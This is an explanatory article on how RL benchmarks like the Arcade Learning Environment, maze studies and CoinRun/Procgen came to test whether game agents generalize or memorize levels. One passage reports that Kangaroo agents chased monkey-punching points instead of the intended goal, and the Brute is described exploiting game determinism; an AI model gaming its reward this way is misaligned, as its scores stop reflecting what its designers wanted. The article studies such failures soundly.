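# The Origins of CoinRun and the Procgen Benchmark

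## How game-playing agents are trained and tested

CoinRun is a small platform video game, and the Procgen Benchmark is a suite of sixteen small games, including CoinRun. Researchers at OpenAI built both to find out whether a game-playing program has learned a skill or has only memorized the levels it practiced on. OpenAI released CoinRun in December 2018, and *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) describes it. Procgen followed in December 2019, with *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). An algorithm builds the levels in both, so researchers can train a program on some levels and test it on others.

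### The training loop

The programs learn by reinforcement learning (RL), a formal version of trial and error. The learner, or agent, plays a game in steps called timesteps. In each timestep, it receives an observation (here, the image on the screen) and picks an action, such as "jump" or "move right". The game then advances and returns the next image and a reward, a number that is very often zero. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best, so it has to learn from the rewards alone.

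An episode is one play from start to finish. In CoinRun, it ends when the character hits an obstacle or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps. The only reward comes from reaching the coin. The return is the total reward in one episode. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is a neural network that takes in the pixels and outputs a probability for each available action. Training adjusts this network to increase the expected return.

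Most algorithms maximize a slightly different sum during training. They multiply a reward k timesteps in the future by γᵏ, where γ is a little below 1, so that earlier rewards count more. A very good CoinRun agent needs between 50 and 500 timesteps to finish a level. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a coin 500 steps away counts for about 61% of its value. At 0.99 it would count for less than 1%, and training would give the agent little incentive to walk toward it. Results tables usually list the undiscounted return, averaged over many episodes.

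Two learning algorithms appear in those tables. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays for a while, PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely, and the agent plays again with the new policy. PPO makes several passes over each batch of play. To keep those passes from damaging the policy, it removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction from its value before the first pass. A fraction of 20% worked best in the original tests.

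*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combines six improvements to an earlier algorithm, the deep Q-network. Its network estimates the expected return from each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Rainbow learns from a large memory of past play, whereas PPO uses fresh batches.

### Overfitting, and why RL rarely checked for it

A high return may not mean that the agent has a skill. The terms for describing this problem come from supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answers. For example, a model trained to tell cats from dogs could get a perfect score on its training photographs by storing each one with its label, but it would be useless on new photographs. This is called overfitting, which means learning particulars of the training data that don't carry over to new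 data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with curve fitting. A straight line is too simple to fit a set of noisy points from a curve, while a polynomial of degree 10 fits those points very well but does badly on new ones.

As a standard precaution, researchers train a model on one part of the data and score it on the rest, where memorized answers don't help. This is necessary with neural networks because they can memorize even random data, as Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) recall in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*.

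For a long time, RL researchers did not usually test agents in separate environments, partly because of how the field states its problem. The textbook version is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for rewards. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return in that one process, and the definition includes no second process for testing. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) connects this with the then-common practice of reporting scores from the training environments. That practice is fine if the agent will only ever play one fixed game, since its score on that game is then what matters.

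In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues argued that overfitting to data was typically not a concern in RL. An agent's own actions determine what data it gets, so there is no fixed data set to overfit, and a simulator can supply fresh data for every evaluation. They worried instead about the human designer. In the well-known Mountain Car task, for instance, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. A designer with unlimited access to the task can keep tuning an algorithm to that one valley and, in the extreme case, submit a ready-made optimal policy that beats every program that actually learns. They proposed scoring algorithms on many environments drawn at random from a distribution, which is close to what OpenAI later did with levels.

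A simulator produces fresh data only if it varies. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau point out that a simulator is a deterministic program whose only noise comes from the random number that starts it off. They argue that if this number is fixed, an agent that plays enough will inevitably memorize what it has seen.

The missing test also affected how researchers designed their agents. RL researchers used regularization, a set of techniques for reducing overfitting, less often than researchers in supervised learning did. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the CoinRun paper, offers a plausible reason, which is that these techniques bring no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same. OpenAI's announcement of the game, published under the same title, likened the usual practice to "testing on your training set".

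### Levels from seeds

Holding levels back for testing requires more levels than human designers can comfortably draw. Procedural generation avoids this limit by creating game content with an algorithm. The algorithm chooses features such as the layout and obstacles using a sequence of numbers that look random but are calculated from a starting number, called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so the algorithm can rebuild any level exactly.

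A toy level generator multiplies the seed by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. It repeats this on each result until it has six numbers. It then places six squares on one line between a start (S) and a coin (C), with a pit (X) wherever the corresponding number is below 6.

| Seed | Numbers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 | S · · · X · · C |
| 2 | 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8 | S · X · · X · C |

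An agent that trains only on seed 1 can collect the coin every time with a fixed routine: three steps, a jump, two more steps. It doesn't need to look at the screen. On seed 2 the same routine drops it into a pit at the second step. An agent with the rule "jump if the next square is a pit" clears both levels, and on seed 1 its score is identical to the memorizer's. (Seed 9 digs three pits in a row, which no one-square jump can clear. Real generators need rules to keep such levels rare.)

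Experimenters split the levels by splitting the seeds, using some for training and others for testing. The toy recipe has only 16 seeds, but a generator that accepts any 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion. If an agent trains on 500 of them, the chance that a randomly drawn test seed is among those 500 is roughly one in 8.6 million, so experimenters can draw test levels from the full range and still treat them as new.

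The original papers also use "seed" for the random starting conditions of a training run. A score averaged "across 3 seeds" is an average over three separate training runs, not three levels.

### The generalization gap

With the levels split, overfitting becomes a number. Write R(π, ℓ) for the expected return of policy π on level ℓ, let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on be the N training levels, and let D be the distribution from which the generator draws levels. Then

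Gap(π) = (1/N) · Σᵢ R(π, ℓᵢ) − E[R(π, ℓ)], with i running from 1 to N and ℓ drawn from D.

The first term is the mean return over the training levels, and the second is the expected return over all the levels the generator can produce. (In supervised learning the subtraction runs the other way, because models there minimize an error, while agents maximize a reward.)

In an invented example, a longer version of the pit game pays 10 points for the coin and nothing otherwise. Agent A trains on four levels and, over many plays, averages 10, 10, 9 and 9 points on them, so the first term is 9.5. Nobody can play billions of levels to get the second term, so the experimenters estimate it. They draw 1,000 new seeds, let the agent play each level once, and count 620 coins, for a mean of 6.2 points. The gap is 9.5 − 6.2 = 3.3 points.

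The average score of 6.2 has some sampling error. When every level gives a reward of either 10 or 0, the standard error is about 0.15 points with 1,000 test levels and about 0.5 with 100, so a small test set could easily hide the difference between two decent agents. For CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues averaged each score over 10,000 episodes.

Now add a second agent to the example, and a third that presses buttons at random:

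| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| B | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Random | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The random agent has the smallest gap but plays the game very badly. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raise this problem in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and they recommend using the return on new levels as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. The choice between A and B is less obvious. A scores slightly higher on new levels, but someone about to use an agent in an unfamiliar setting might reasonably prefer B, because its training score was a better guide to its score on new levels. The return on new levels equals the return on training levels minus the gap, so researchers can improve an agent by raising its training return or by shrinking the gap. Kirk and colleagues observe that RL researchers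 who aren't concerned with generalization tend to raise the training return, tacitly assuming that the gap will stay the same.

The gap depends heavily on N and on how much the levels vary. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained a simulated robot arm to throw a ball into a box whose position changed with the seed. Five training seeds were enough for it to handle 100 unseen positions. When they put five boxes in the scene and told the agent which one was the target, it still overfit with 100 training seeds. A small addition to a task can greatly increase the number of levels needed, and most video games are far more complex than the throwing task.

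### Three tests

The meaning of an agent's score depends on which levels were used to test it. The easiest test is to run the agent on its training levels again. This shows whether training worked at all, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that memorized the level generated from seed 1 from one that watches for pits.

Testing an agent on new levels from the same distribution separates overfitting from a change in difficulty. The generator and its settings stay the same and only the seeds change, so the new levels are on average no harder than the old ones, and a drop in return beyond sampling error is overfitting. The test has to be zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no further training once it meets the new levels. Otherwise it could learn the test levels too, and its score would reflect both what it knew beforehand and how fast it learns.

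The most demanding test changes the distribution itself. In the pit game, that might mean strips twice as long, or pits of a new color. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a robot that trains in simulation and then has to work in the real world. Scores from this kind of test are harder to interpret, because the changed levels may be more difficult for any agent, including one that never overfit. One way to check is to train a second agent directly on the changed levels and see how well it does. A seed also fixes everything about a level at once, so experimenters who want to lengthen the strips and leave the rest alone have to change the generator's settings instead of picking different seeds. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues argue against benchmarks that rely on procedural generation alone, and they recommend adding factors that researchers can control one at a time.

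Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting from overfitting by what the agent is meant to do, so a poor result on changed levels isn't always a fault. An agent that handles every six-square strip but fails on twelve-square ones is well fitted if it was only meant to cross six-square strips. If it was meant to cross strips of any length, it has overfit, even with a gap of zero on the six-square levels.

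## Atari games and agents that memorize action sequences

For most of the 2010s, RL researchers compared their agents on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced in 2013. It runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, on a program that emulates the console's hardware. The agent receives the screen as an image of 210 by 160 pixels and picks one of 18 actions, each a joystick position with or without the button pressed. The reward is the change in the player's score.

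*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons for the benchmark's appeal. The games vary enough to require general competence, people find them challenging, and an independent party designed them, so researchers could not shape them to suit their own algorithms. In 2015 the deep Q-network (DQN), the algorithm that Rainbow extends, played a large fraction of the games at a human level. By 2018 hundreds of papers had used the benchmark.

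In a typical experiment, researchers trained a separate agent on each game for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. They then reported each agent's score on the game it had trained on.

### A console without randomness

This practice was risky because the ALE was deterministic. Every game began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same outcome.

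The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, but people playing at home rarely noticed. In *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain how programmers worked around this. A game calculated random-looking numbers from a seed stored in the cartridge and advanced to the next number every frame, even on the title screen. Since people take an unpredictable amount of time to start playing, each playthrough began at a different point in the sequence. A program can start on the same frame every time, and the ALE contained code to guarantee a single starting state. In *River Raid*, the random numbers make enemies harder to predict, but an agent that repeated its actions would meet the same enemies in the same places.

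Each Atari game was like the pit game with only one seed, so an agent that repeated a fixed sequence of actions could in principle score as well as one that had learned a real skill.

### A split between games

Bellemare and colleagues, who created the ALE, divided the games into a training set and a test set so that they could choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training begins, such as the size of each learning step. They chose these settings using only the training games (*Asterix*, *Beam Rider*, *Freeway*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*). They then used the same settings to train and evaluate the agent on the test games, so it still practiced on every game that counted toward its results.

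The split protects against the kind of overfitting that worried Whiteson and colleagues, in which a designer tunes an algorithm to a few familiar tasks, but it can't reveal whether an agent has memorized its game. Even that protection was unreliable in practice. Machado and colleagues found that some later papers chose hyperparameters using the whole suite, and some tuned them separately for each game. They recommended going back to the split.

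### The Brute

Some of the ALE's creators also built an algorithm, the Brute, that deliberately exploits determinism. It stores every action taken since the start of an episode and the screens that followed. Each history is a node in a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each action leads along a branch to a longer history.

In a game with random events, a learner has to try an action many times to find out what it usually leads to. In a deterministic game, one try is enough. The Brute therefore records the result of each action once and calculates the value of an action a after a history h as

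q(h, a) = r(h, a) + max over b of q(h′, b),

where r is the immediate reward, h′ is the longer history that results, and b runs over the actions available there. Actions that the Brute has never tried count as minus infinity. The value is therefore the highest score that the Brute already knows how to collect from that point on, and the true best score can only be equal or higher.

Learning takes four steps:

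1. Starting from the root, the Brute follows the actions with the highest recorded values.
2. Occasionally it takes a random action instead. This becomes rarer at points that it has visited often, so it searches less near the start of the game and concentrates on extending promising paths.
3. When the episode ends, it works backward through the actions it took and updates their values with the formula.
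4. It starts again from the root.

In the pit game from seed 1, the pit is on the fourth square and the coin is worth 10 points. Suppose the Brute steps forward four times in its first episode, falls into the pit and scores nothing. All four steps get a value of 0. In a later episode, a random action makes it jump at the fourth decision. It has no records beyond that point, so it chooses at random, happens to step forward twice and reaches the coin. Working backward, it gives a value of 10 to the last two steps, the jump and the first three steps, while the step into the pit keeps its 0. From then on it repeats the winning sequence, apart from an occasional random action.

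The Brute uses the screens only to tell one history from another, without learning what a pit looks like. It would perform just as well if someone replaced each distinct image with its own arbitrary number.

In a 2015 paper, Bellemare and colleagues reported that this crude method beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. When Machado and colleagues later compared it with DQN on the five training games under a different protocol, it won only on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*, so the 45 wins don't mean that memorizing beats learning in general. They do show that a high Atari score was weak evidence that an agent could respond to what was on the screen.

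### Adding randomness

An agent can end up memorizing action sequences even if it wasn't designed to. Hausknecht and Stone tested two neural-network agents produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of networks and keeps the best ones. The first agent had evolved on the deterministic games and was known to memorize action sequences. The second had evolved on the same games with a 0.5% chance of a random action in each frame. It scored lower than the first in the deterministic games but coped better with disturbances.

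Hausknecht and Stone then ran both agents on 61 games with three kinds of randomness, looking for one that would worsen the memorizing agent's performance without affecting the other's.

- **A random wait at the start.** The agent did nothing for between 0 and 499 steps before it began to play. This changed the memorizing agent's score in every game except *Pitfall*, where it scored zero either way, but it also did considerable harm to the second agent.
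- **Random actions.** Replacing even 0.5% of the actions with random ones was enough to drastically lower the memorizing agent's scores.
- **Repeated actions.** Sometimes the game repeated the agent's last action for an extra frame. This hurt the memorizing agent the most and the other agent the least.

Each result came from a single evaluation of the 61 games, so the experiment is better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the exact size of their effects.

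Machado and colleagues turned the third method into a standard feature of the ALE, called sticky actions. If the agent chooses action a at time t, the action Aₜ that the emulator actually carries out is

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" recommends setting the stickiness ς to 0.25. This means that in every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. A new action therefore starts on time with probability 75%, one frame late with probability 18.75%, and two frames late with probability about 4.7%. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than six milliseconds.

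A player who watches the screen can easily correct for such a short delay, but the delay quickly ruins a memorized sequence. If a routine changes action ten times and each change has to happen on exactly the right frame, it succeeds with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. With 20 changes, the probability falls to about 0.3%. The same choices also now lead to many different histories, so the Brute's chance of returning to one it has already recorded shrinks exponentially with the length of the history.

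Other researchers had tried different remedies. DQN's creators made the agent wait for a random number of steps at the start of each test episode, and another group started episodes from positions that a human player had reached. Machado and colleagues object that the game is still deterministic after the start, so methods like the Brute still do well. The random wait has no effect in *Freeway*. Replacing some actions with random ones adds randomness throughout the episode, but it can also hurt good players. In *Q\*bert*, one wrong move can send the character off the edge of the pyramid.

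Three algorithms were each trained for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions. The third, Sarsa(λ), estimates the value of actions from hand-designed features of the screen instead of using a neural network. Each cell in the table gives the average score without sticky actions, then the average with them.

| Game | Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
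| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost more than 95% of its score on *Asterix*, and DQN lost 11%. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute suffered substantially. That is fair for DQN, whose scores rose slightly on two games. But Sarsa(λ) lost 18% on *Asterix* and 19% on *Space Invaders*, and the second drop is too large to be chance over 24 trials. Either sticky actions make these games a little harder for some agents that don't exploit determinism, or Sarsa(λ) had benefited somewhat from determinism.

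The experiment distinguishes an agent that replays a sequence from one that reacts to the screen. DQN clearly reacts to the screen, but a policy that does so can still depend on details of the one game it has practiced. With sticky actions, the agent still starts in the same place and meets the same enemies in the same colors, in situations that differ from its training by a few frames. In the pit game, this would be like varying the timing of the steps while leaving the pit on the fourth square. Maze experiments from the same year showed that sticky actions can fail to detect badly overfitted networks.

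### OpenAI's charge against the ALE

In the Procgen paper of December 2019, Cobbe and colleagues made a similar criticism, citing studies in which agents had overfit to surprisingly large sets of training levels in other environments. They wrote that this evidence "raises the possibility that overfitting pervades classic benchmarks" such as the ALE. They considered sticky actions a superficial remedy because agents still keep encountering nearly identical states.

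They suggested that this might be happening, but did not say that they had measured overfitting in Atari games. They had no straightforward way to do so in the ALE, which has no generator to supply new levels of the same kind. The closest they came was to imitate Atari-style training in Procgen by giving agents a fixed sequence of levels.

### Other versions of the same games

The original console had switches that changed a game's mode or difficulty, which offered a partial substitute for new levels. Machado and colleagues added these options to the ALE. *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, has 16 versions (eight modes, each with two difficulty settings), and *Space Invaders* has 32, but 12 of the 60 games have only one. Machado and colleagues meant the versions mainly for research on transfer, which is whether practice in one game speeds up learning in another.

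They also let researchers train an agent on one version of a game and test it on another. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested DQN agents this way, and their skill did not transfer to harder versions without further training.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, accept this finding but point out that a low score on a harder version doesn't prove that the agent learned the original game in the wrong way. To rule out difficulty as the explanation, they made the games easier or changed them in ways that should hardly matter to a player.

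They used HackAtari, a tool introduced in *HackAtari* (2024). The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game is running. In *Pong*, for example, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down, so the position of its paddle is a good clue to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents use this clue. HackAtari can remove it by freezing the opponent whenever the ball is traveling toward the agent, which makes no difference to a player who watches the ball.

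Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, and the sticky-action probability was 0.25 in both training and testing. The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games and got usable data from 128 participants. Each participant practiced the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The table shows scores on the original game and then on the altered one. IMPALA learns from many copies of a game at once, and its agent used a more complex network than DQN's.

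| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| *Kangaroo*: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
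| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Because the games use different scoring scales, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues measured each agent's margin over a random player and divided the change in that margin by its original value. In *Pong*, where a random player scores about −20.6 in both versions, DQN's margin fell from 39.6 points to 5.6, a loss of 86%. By this measure, even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games, while people improved on 13 games.

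The comparison with people is imperfect because everyone played the altered version last, so part of their improvement may be extra practice. They were also beginners, whose low scores had less room to fall than those of an agent that had played for the equivalent of weeks. The agents' own results don't depend on that comparison. A change of color in *Breakout* doesn't make the ball any harder to hit, but PPO lost about 99% of its margin over a random player. These agents had trained and tested with sticky actions, so a policy can cope with random delays and still depend on the color of a paddle.

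The failures have more than one cause. In *Kangaroo*, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys also earns points. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues found that agents prioritized the punching, so removing the monkeys removes their main source of points. The *Kangaroo* failure is arguably due to a flawed reward rather than overfitting, since the agents had found an effective way to earn the reward they were trained on. In *Pong*, the agent pursued the intended goal but relied on a cue that worked only because the opponent always behaved the same way.

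*Ms. Pac-Man* comes closest to what CoinRun later tested, because the altered game has the same rules and a different layout. DQN lost 90% of its margin over a random player in the new maze. People lost 37%, which the researchers attribute partly to fatigue and perhaps to routes that worked only in the first maze. The result shows a failure to adapt but doesn't measure a generalization gap, because a single new maze can't provide an average over unseen levels and this one wasn't drawn from the same distribution as the training maze.

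*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests by rebuilding 45 Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly. By editing the console's memory, researchers could remove the monkeys from *Kangaroo* but not move its ladders. They can do both in the rebuilt game. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games and tested the agents on altered versions without further training. Scores fell on most of the alterations, including some that made a game easier and some that only changed the images of objects. Sticky actions were off in these experiments, so the results are weaker evidence than the 2025 results about whether agents that can handle random delays are still fragile.

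Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues warn that an edited game may be an unfair test, because the edit can also alter the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy. They recommend reporting changes to a game's appearance, rules and rewards separately, and keeping simplified versions apart from harder ones.

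## Maze experiments that separated training levels from test levels

Researchers who write their own game can avoid the problems of edited Atari games by using one generator for both training and test levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues did this with small mazes in April 2018, eight months before OpenAI released CoinRun. They built a custom game instead of using Atari so they could control how difficult and regular the levels were.

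### The maze game

The agent moves around a grid that contains five objects. A red diamond and a blue diamond are worth 1 point each, while a bomb and a thunderbolt each subtract 1 point. A key is worth 0.1 and ends the episode. The best possible score in every maze is therefore 2.1, for collecting both diamonds and then the key. The agent loses 0.01 each time it walks into a wall, and 1 point if it hasn't taken the key within 200 steps.

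The game has three versions. The basic one is an empty room of 9 by 9 squares. Another is a 13-by-13 room with eight obstacles, and the hardest is a 13-by-13 room with long internal walls that form tunnels. The generator makes sure the agent can always reach the key and everything worth collecting.

Each level's seed determines the walls, the objects and the agent's starting square. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels and kept a separate pool of seeds for testing.

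The agents learned with A3C, an algorithm in which several workers play their own copies of the game and send updates to a shared network. The researchers added one more worker, which regularly copied the latest network and played only test levels. It sent no updates back, so the researchers could track the test reward throughout training without the agent learning from the test levels.

RL training sometimes fails because of an unlucky start, so for each setting the researchers ran 20 training jobs with varying networks and kept those with the highest training reward. Because they didn't select on test reward, this could not make the agents look better at generalizing than they were.

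### Perfect training scores, different test scores

The table shows the average reward of the best three agents in the basic mazes. The convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole grid, while the fully connected networks have separate connections for every square.

| Training levels | Training reward, both networks | Test reward, convolutional | Test reward, fully connected |
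|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Judged by training rewards alone, all eight kinds of agent appeared to have mastered the game. On new levels, the convolutional agents trained on 10 mazes scored slightly lower than an agent that finds one diamond and then times out, while those trained on 10,000 played almost perfectly. In harder versions of the game, the agents still reached the best possible training reward, but their test rewards were lower.

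The choice of network also affected performance on new levels. A diamond is worth the same wherever it lies. A convolutional network has this regularity built in, because a filter that detects a diamond in one corner also detects it in another, while a fully connected network has to learn it from examples. As a result, convolutional agents trained on 1,000 levels scored 0.4 points higher on new levels than fully connected agents, although the gap did not appear during training. OpenAI later compared two convolutional networks in CoinRun for similar reasons.

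### The randomized-reward test

Memorization could plausibly have been a minor problem in RL, because the networks are usually smaller than in supervised learning and an agent passes through a huge number of different positions even if it has few levels. To find out how much such networks could memorize, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues created training levels with little or nothing else to learn.

In these levels, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability p. The seed determined the flips, so a given level always had the same rewards. They rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1, discarded levels in which every object had a negative reward, and left the test levels unchanged.

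At p = 0.5, an object's appearance doesn't predict its value. The red diamond might add a point in level 17 and subtract one in level 18. An agent can't tell which objects to collect unless it recognizes the level, so an agent that reaches a high training reward must have memorized which objects are good in each level.

The table shows the results for convolutional networks in the basic mazes. Each cell gives the training reward, then the test reward.

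| Training levels | p = 0 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1, −0.1 | 2.1, −0.3 | 2.1, −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1, 1.2 | 2.1, 0.9 | 2.1, −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1, 2.0 | 2.0, 1.1 | 2.0, −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1, 2.1 | 1.6, 1.5 | 1.2, −0.1 |

With 1,000 levels and p = 0.5, the agents averaged a reward of 2.0 in training and −0.1 on test levels. Each level has four objects besides the key, so these agents had memorized the signs of about 4,000 rewards almost perfectly. At 10,000 levels they began to run out of capacity, and the average training reward fell to 1.2. Larger convolutional networks raised it to 1.6.

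The results for p = 0.2 show how running out of capacity can improve an agent's test performance. Most diamonds are still good at this setting, so an agent can learn the usual rule or memorize the exceptions. With 1,000 training levels, the agent memorized nearly all the exceptions and scored 1.1 on the test levels. With 10,000, it could not memorize them all, and its training reward dropped to 1.6 while its test reward rose to 1.5.

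However, a network that can memorize a lot can still learn a skill. The larger convolutional networks memorized random rewards at least roughly as well as the fully connected ones, but did better on new mazes when the rewards followed the normal rules. What a network learns depends on its training levels as well as its size.

### Randomness as a remedy and as a detector

Atari researchers had added randomness to the games to deal with algorithms such as the Brute, which replays memorized actions. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested two of these kinds of randomness, sticky actions and random starts, in the mazes. A random start puts the agent on a random square of an otherwise unchanged level.

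They first used the methods during training, to see whether they would prevent overfitting. Random starts improved the test rewards a little, and sticky actions with a stickiness of 0.25 had a similar effect, both alone and combined with random starts. But in the basic mazes, the agents could still memorize levels with random rewards almost perfectly. In the version with obstacles, the combination made it harder to memorize a large number of random levels. In the tunnels, the combination made no significant difference to the training scores, and serious overfitting remained.

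Some kinds of randomness do help in some games. Cobbe and colleagues later found that in CoinRun, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved its performance on new levels. They expected the benefit to vary substantially between games.

The researchers then trained agents without added randomness and tested them on the training levels with randomness added. If this method could detect overfitting, overfitted agents would do badly on the test. In the basic mazes, however, agents that did poorly on new levels kept their high scores on the training levels under sticky actions, random starts or both.

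The behavior of one agent, trained on only ten tunnel mazes, helps explain this. In an unseen maze, it picked up a nearby object and stayed in a corner until time ran out. In a training maze with sticky actions, it collected both diamonds and reached the key, losing only a few hundredths of a point. When a repeated action moved it one square off course, it walked back. It had probably visited the neighboring squares during training, because its policy was partly random. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues describe what it had learned as a "soft" lookup table, a memorized solution for each maze that also covers small deviations.

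This agent failed when tested from a random start. Placed on a distant square of the same training maze, it was stuck in one corner for all 200 steps. An agent trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards found its way easily from a new starting square. It had learned to navigate mazes in general, but it had also memorized which objects to collect in each one. Random starts can therefore reveal that an agent is unable to navigate, but not that it has memorized which objects to collect.

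Most of these tests used a milder version of sticky actions than the one described earlier for Atari games. The game repeated the action the agent had *chosen* one step before, not the one it had carried out, so no action was ever more than a step late. In one training maze, the ten-level agent still collected everything at a stickiness of 0.99. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also tried the version in which delays can build up. At high stickiness, scores collapsed in almost the same way for agents trained on 10 levels and on 10,000. Neither version could distinguish an agent that had overfit from one that hadn't.

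They concluded that researchers should keep training and test levels separate even when the game is already random. Maze experiments now routinely do this. *SERA* (2026), for instance, uses 7,424 training mazes and 400 held-out ones, while the agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) get a new maze in every training episode.

OpenAI adopted much of this design. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that their work on CoinRun "mirrors" the maze study in measuring how overfitting depends on the number of training levels. They also built their own maze game, RandomMazes, and went further by looking for techniques to reduce overfitting.

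### Generated levels for four arcade games

The mazes are much simpler than most video games. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, June 2018) tested agents on more varied games from the General Video Game AI framework (GVG-AI), a collection of over 160 games written in a simple description language. Each level is stored as a grid of text characters, so a program can easily write new ones.

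They wrote level generators for four games. In *Zelda*, the player must find a key and reach a door without being killed by enemies. In *Frogs*, based on *Frogger*, the player crosses roads and rivers. In *Boulderdash*, the player digs for gems under falling boulders, and in *Solarfox*, the player collects gems while dodging fire. The *Zelda* generator builds a maze, removes some of its walls, puts the player on a random empty square, and places the key, the door and the enemies far away. A difficulty setting between 0 and 1 controls features such as the number of enemies and the complexity of the layout.

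Justesen and colleagues trained the agents with A2C, a variant of A3C, and tested them on generated levels and on the five human-designed levels that came with each game. The table shows the *Zelda* scores after 60 million training steps.

| Training levels | Human-designed level 0 | Human-designed level 4 | Generated, difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 only | 6.97 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
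| Generated, difficulty 1 | 2.40 | −0.62 | 3.56 |
| None (random actions) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Maximum possible | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

The agent trained on level 0 came close to the maximum score on that level but did worse on level 4 than an agent pressing buttons at random. Training on generated levels clearly helped with other generated levels, but not with level 4. Training on four human-designed levels prepared an agent for the fifth better than training on unlimited generated levels. Justesen and colleagues describe this as overfitting at a higher level, in which an agent learns the patterns of a generator instead of those of a single level.

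The same problem was more severe in *Frogs*. Agents that trained only at the highest difficulty never learned to win. Justesen and colleagues then started training at difficulty 0, raising it by 0.01 after each win and lowering it by 0.01 after each loss. With this method, agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. One of the human-designed levels has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The researchers could not fully explain the failures on the other four.

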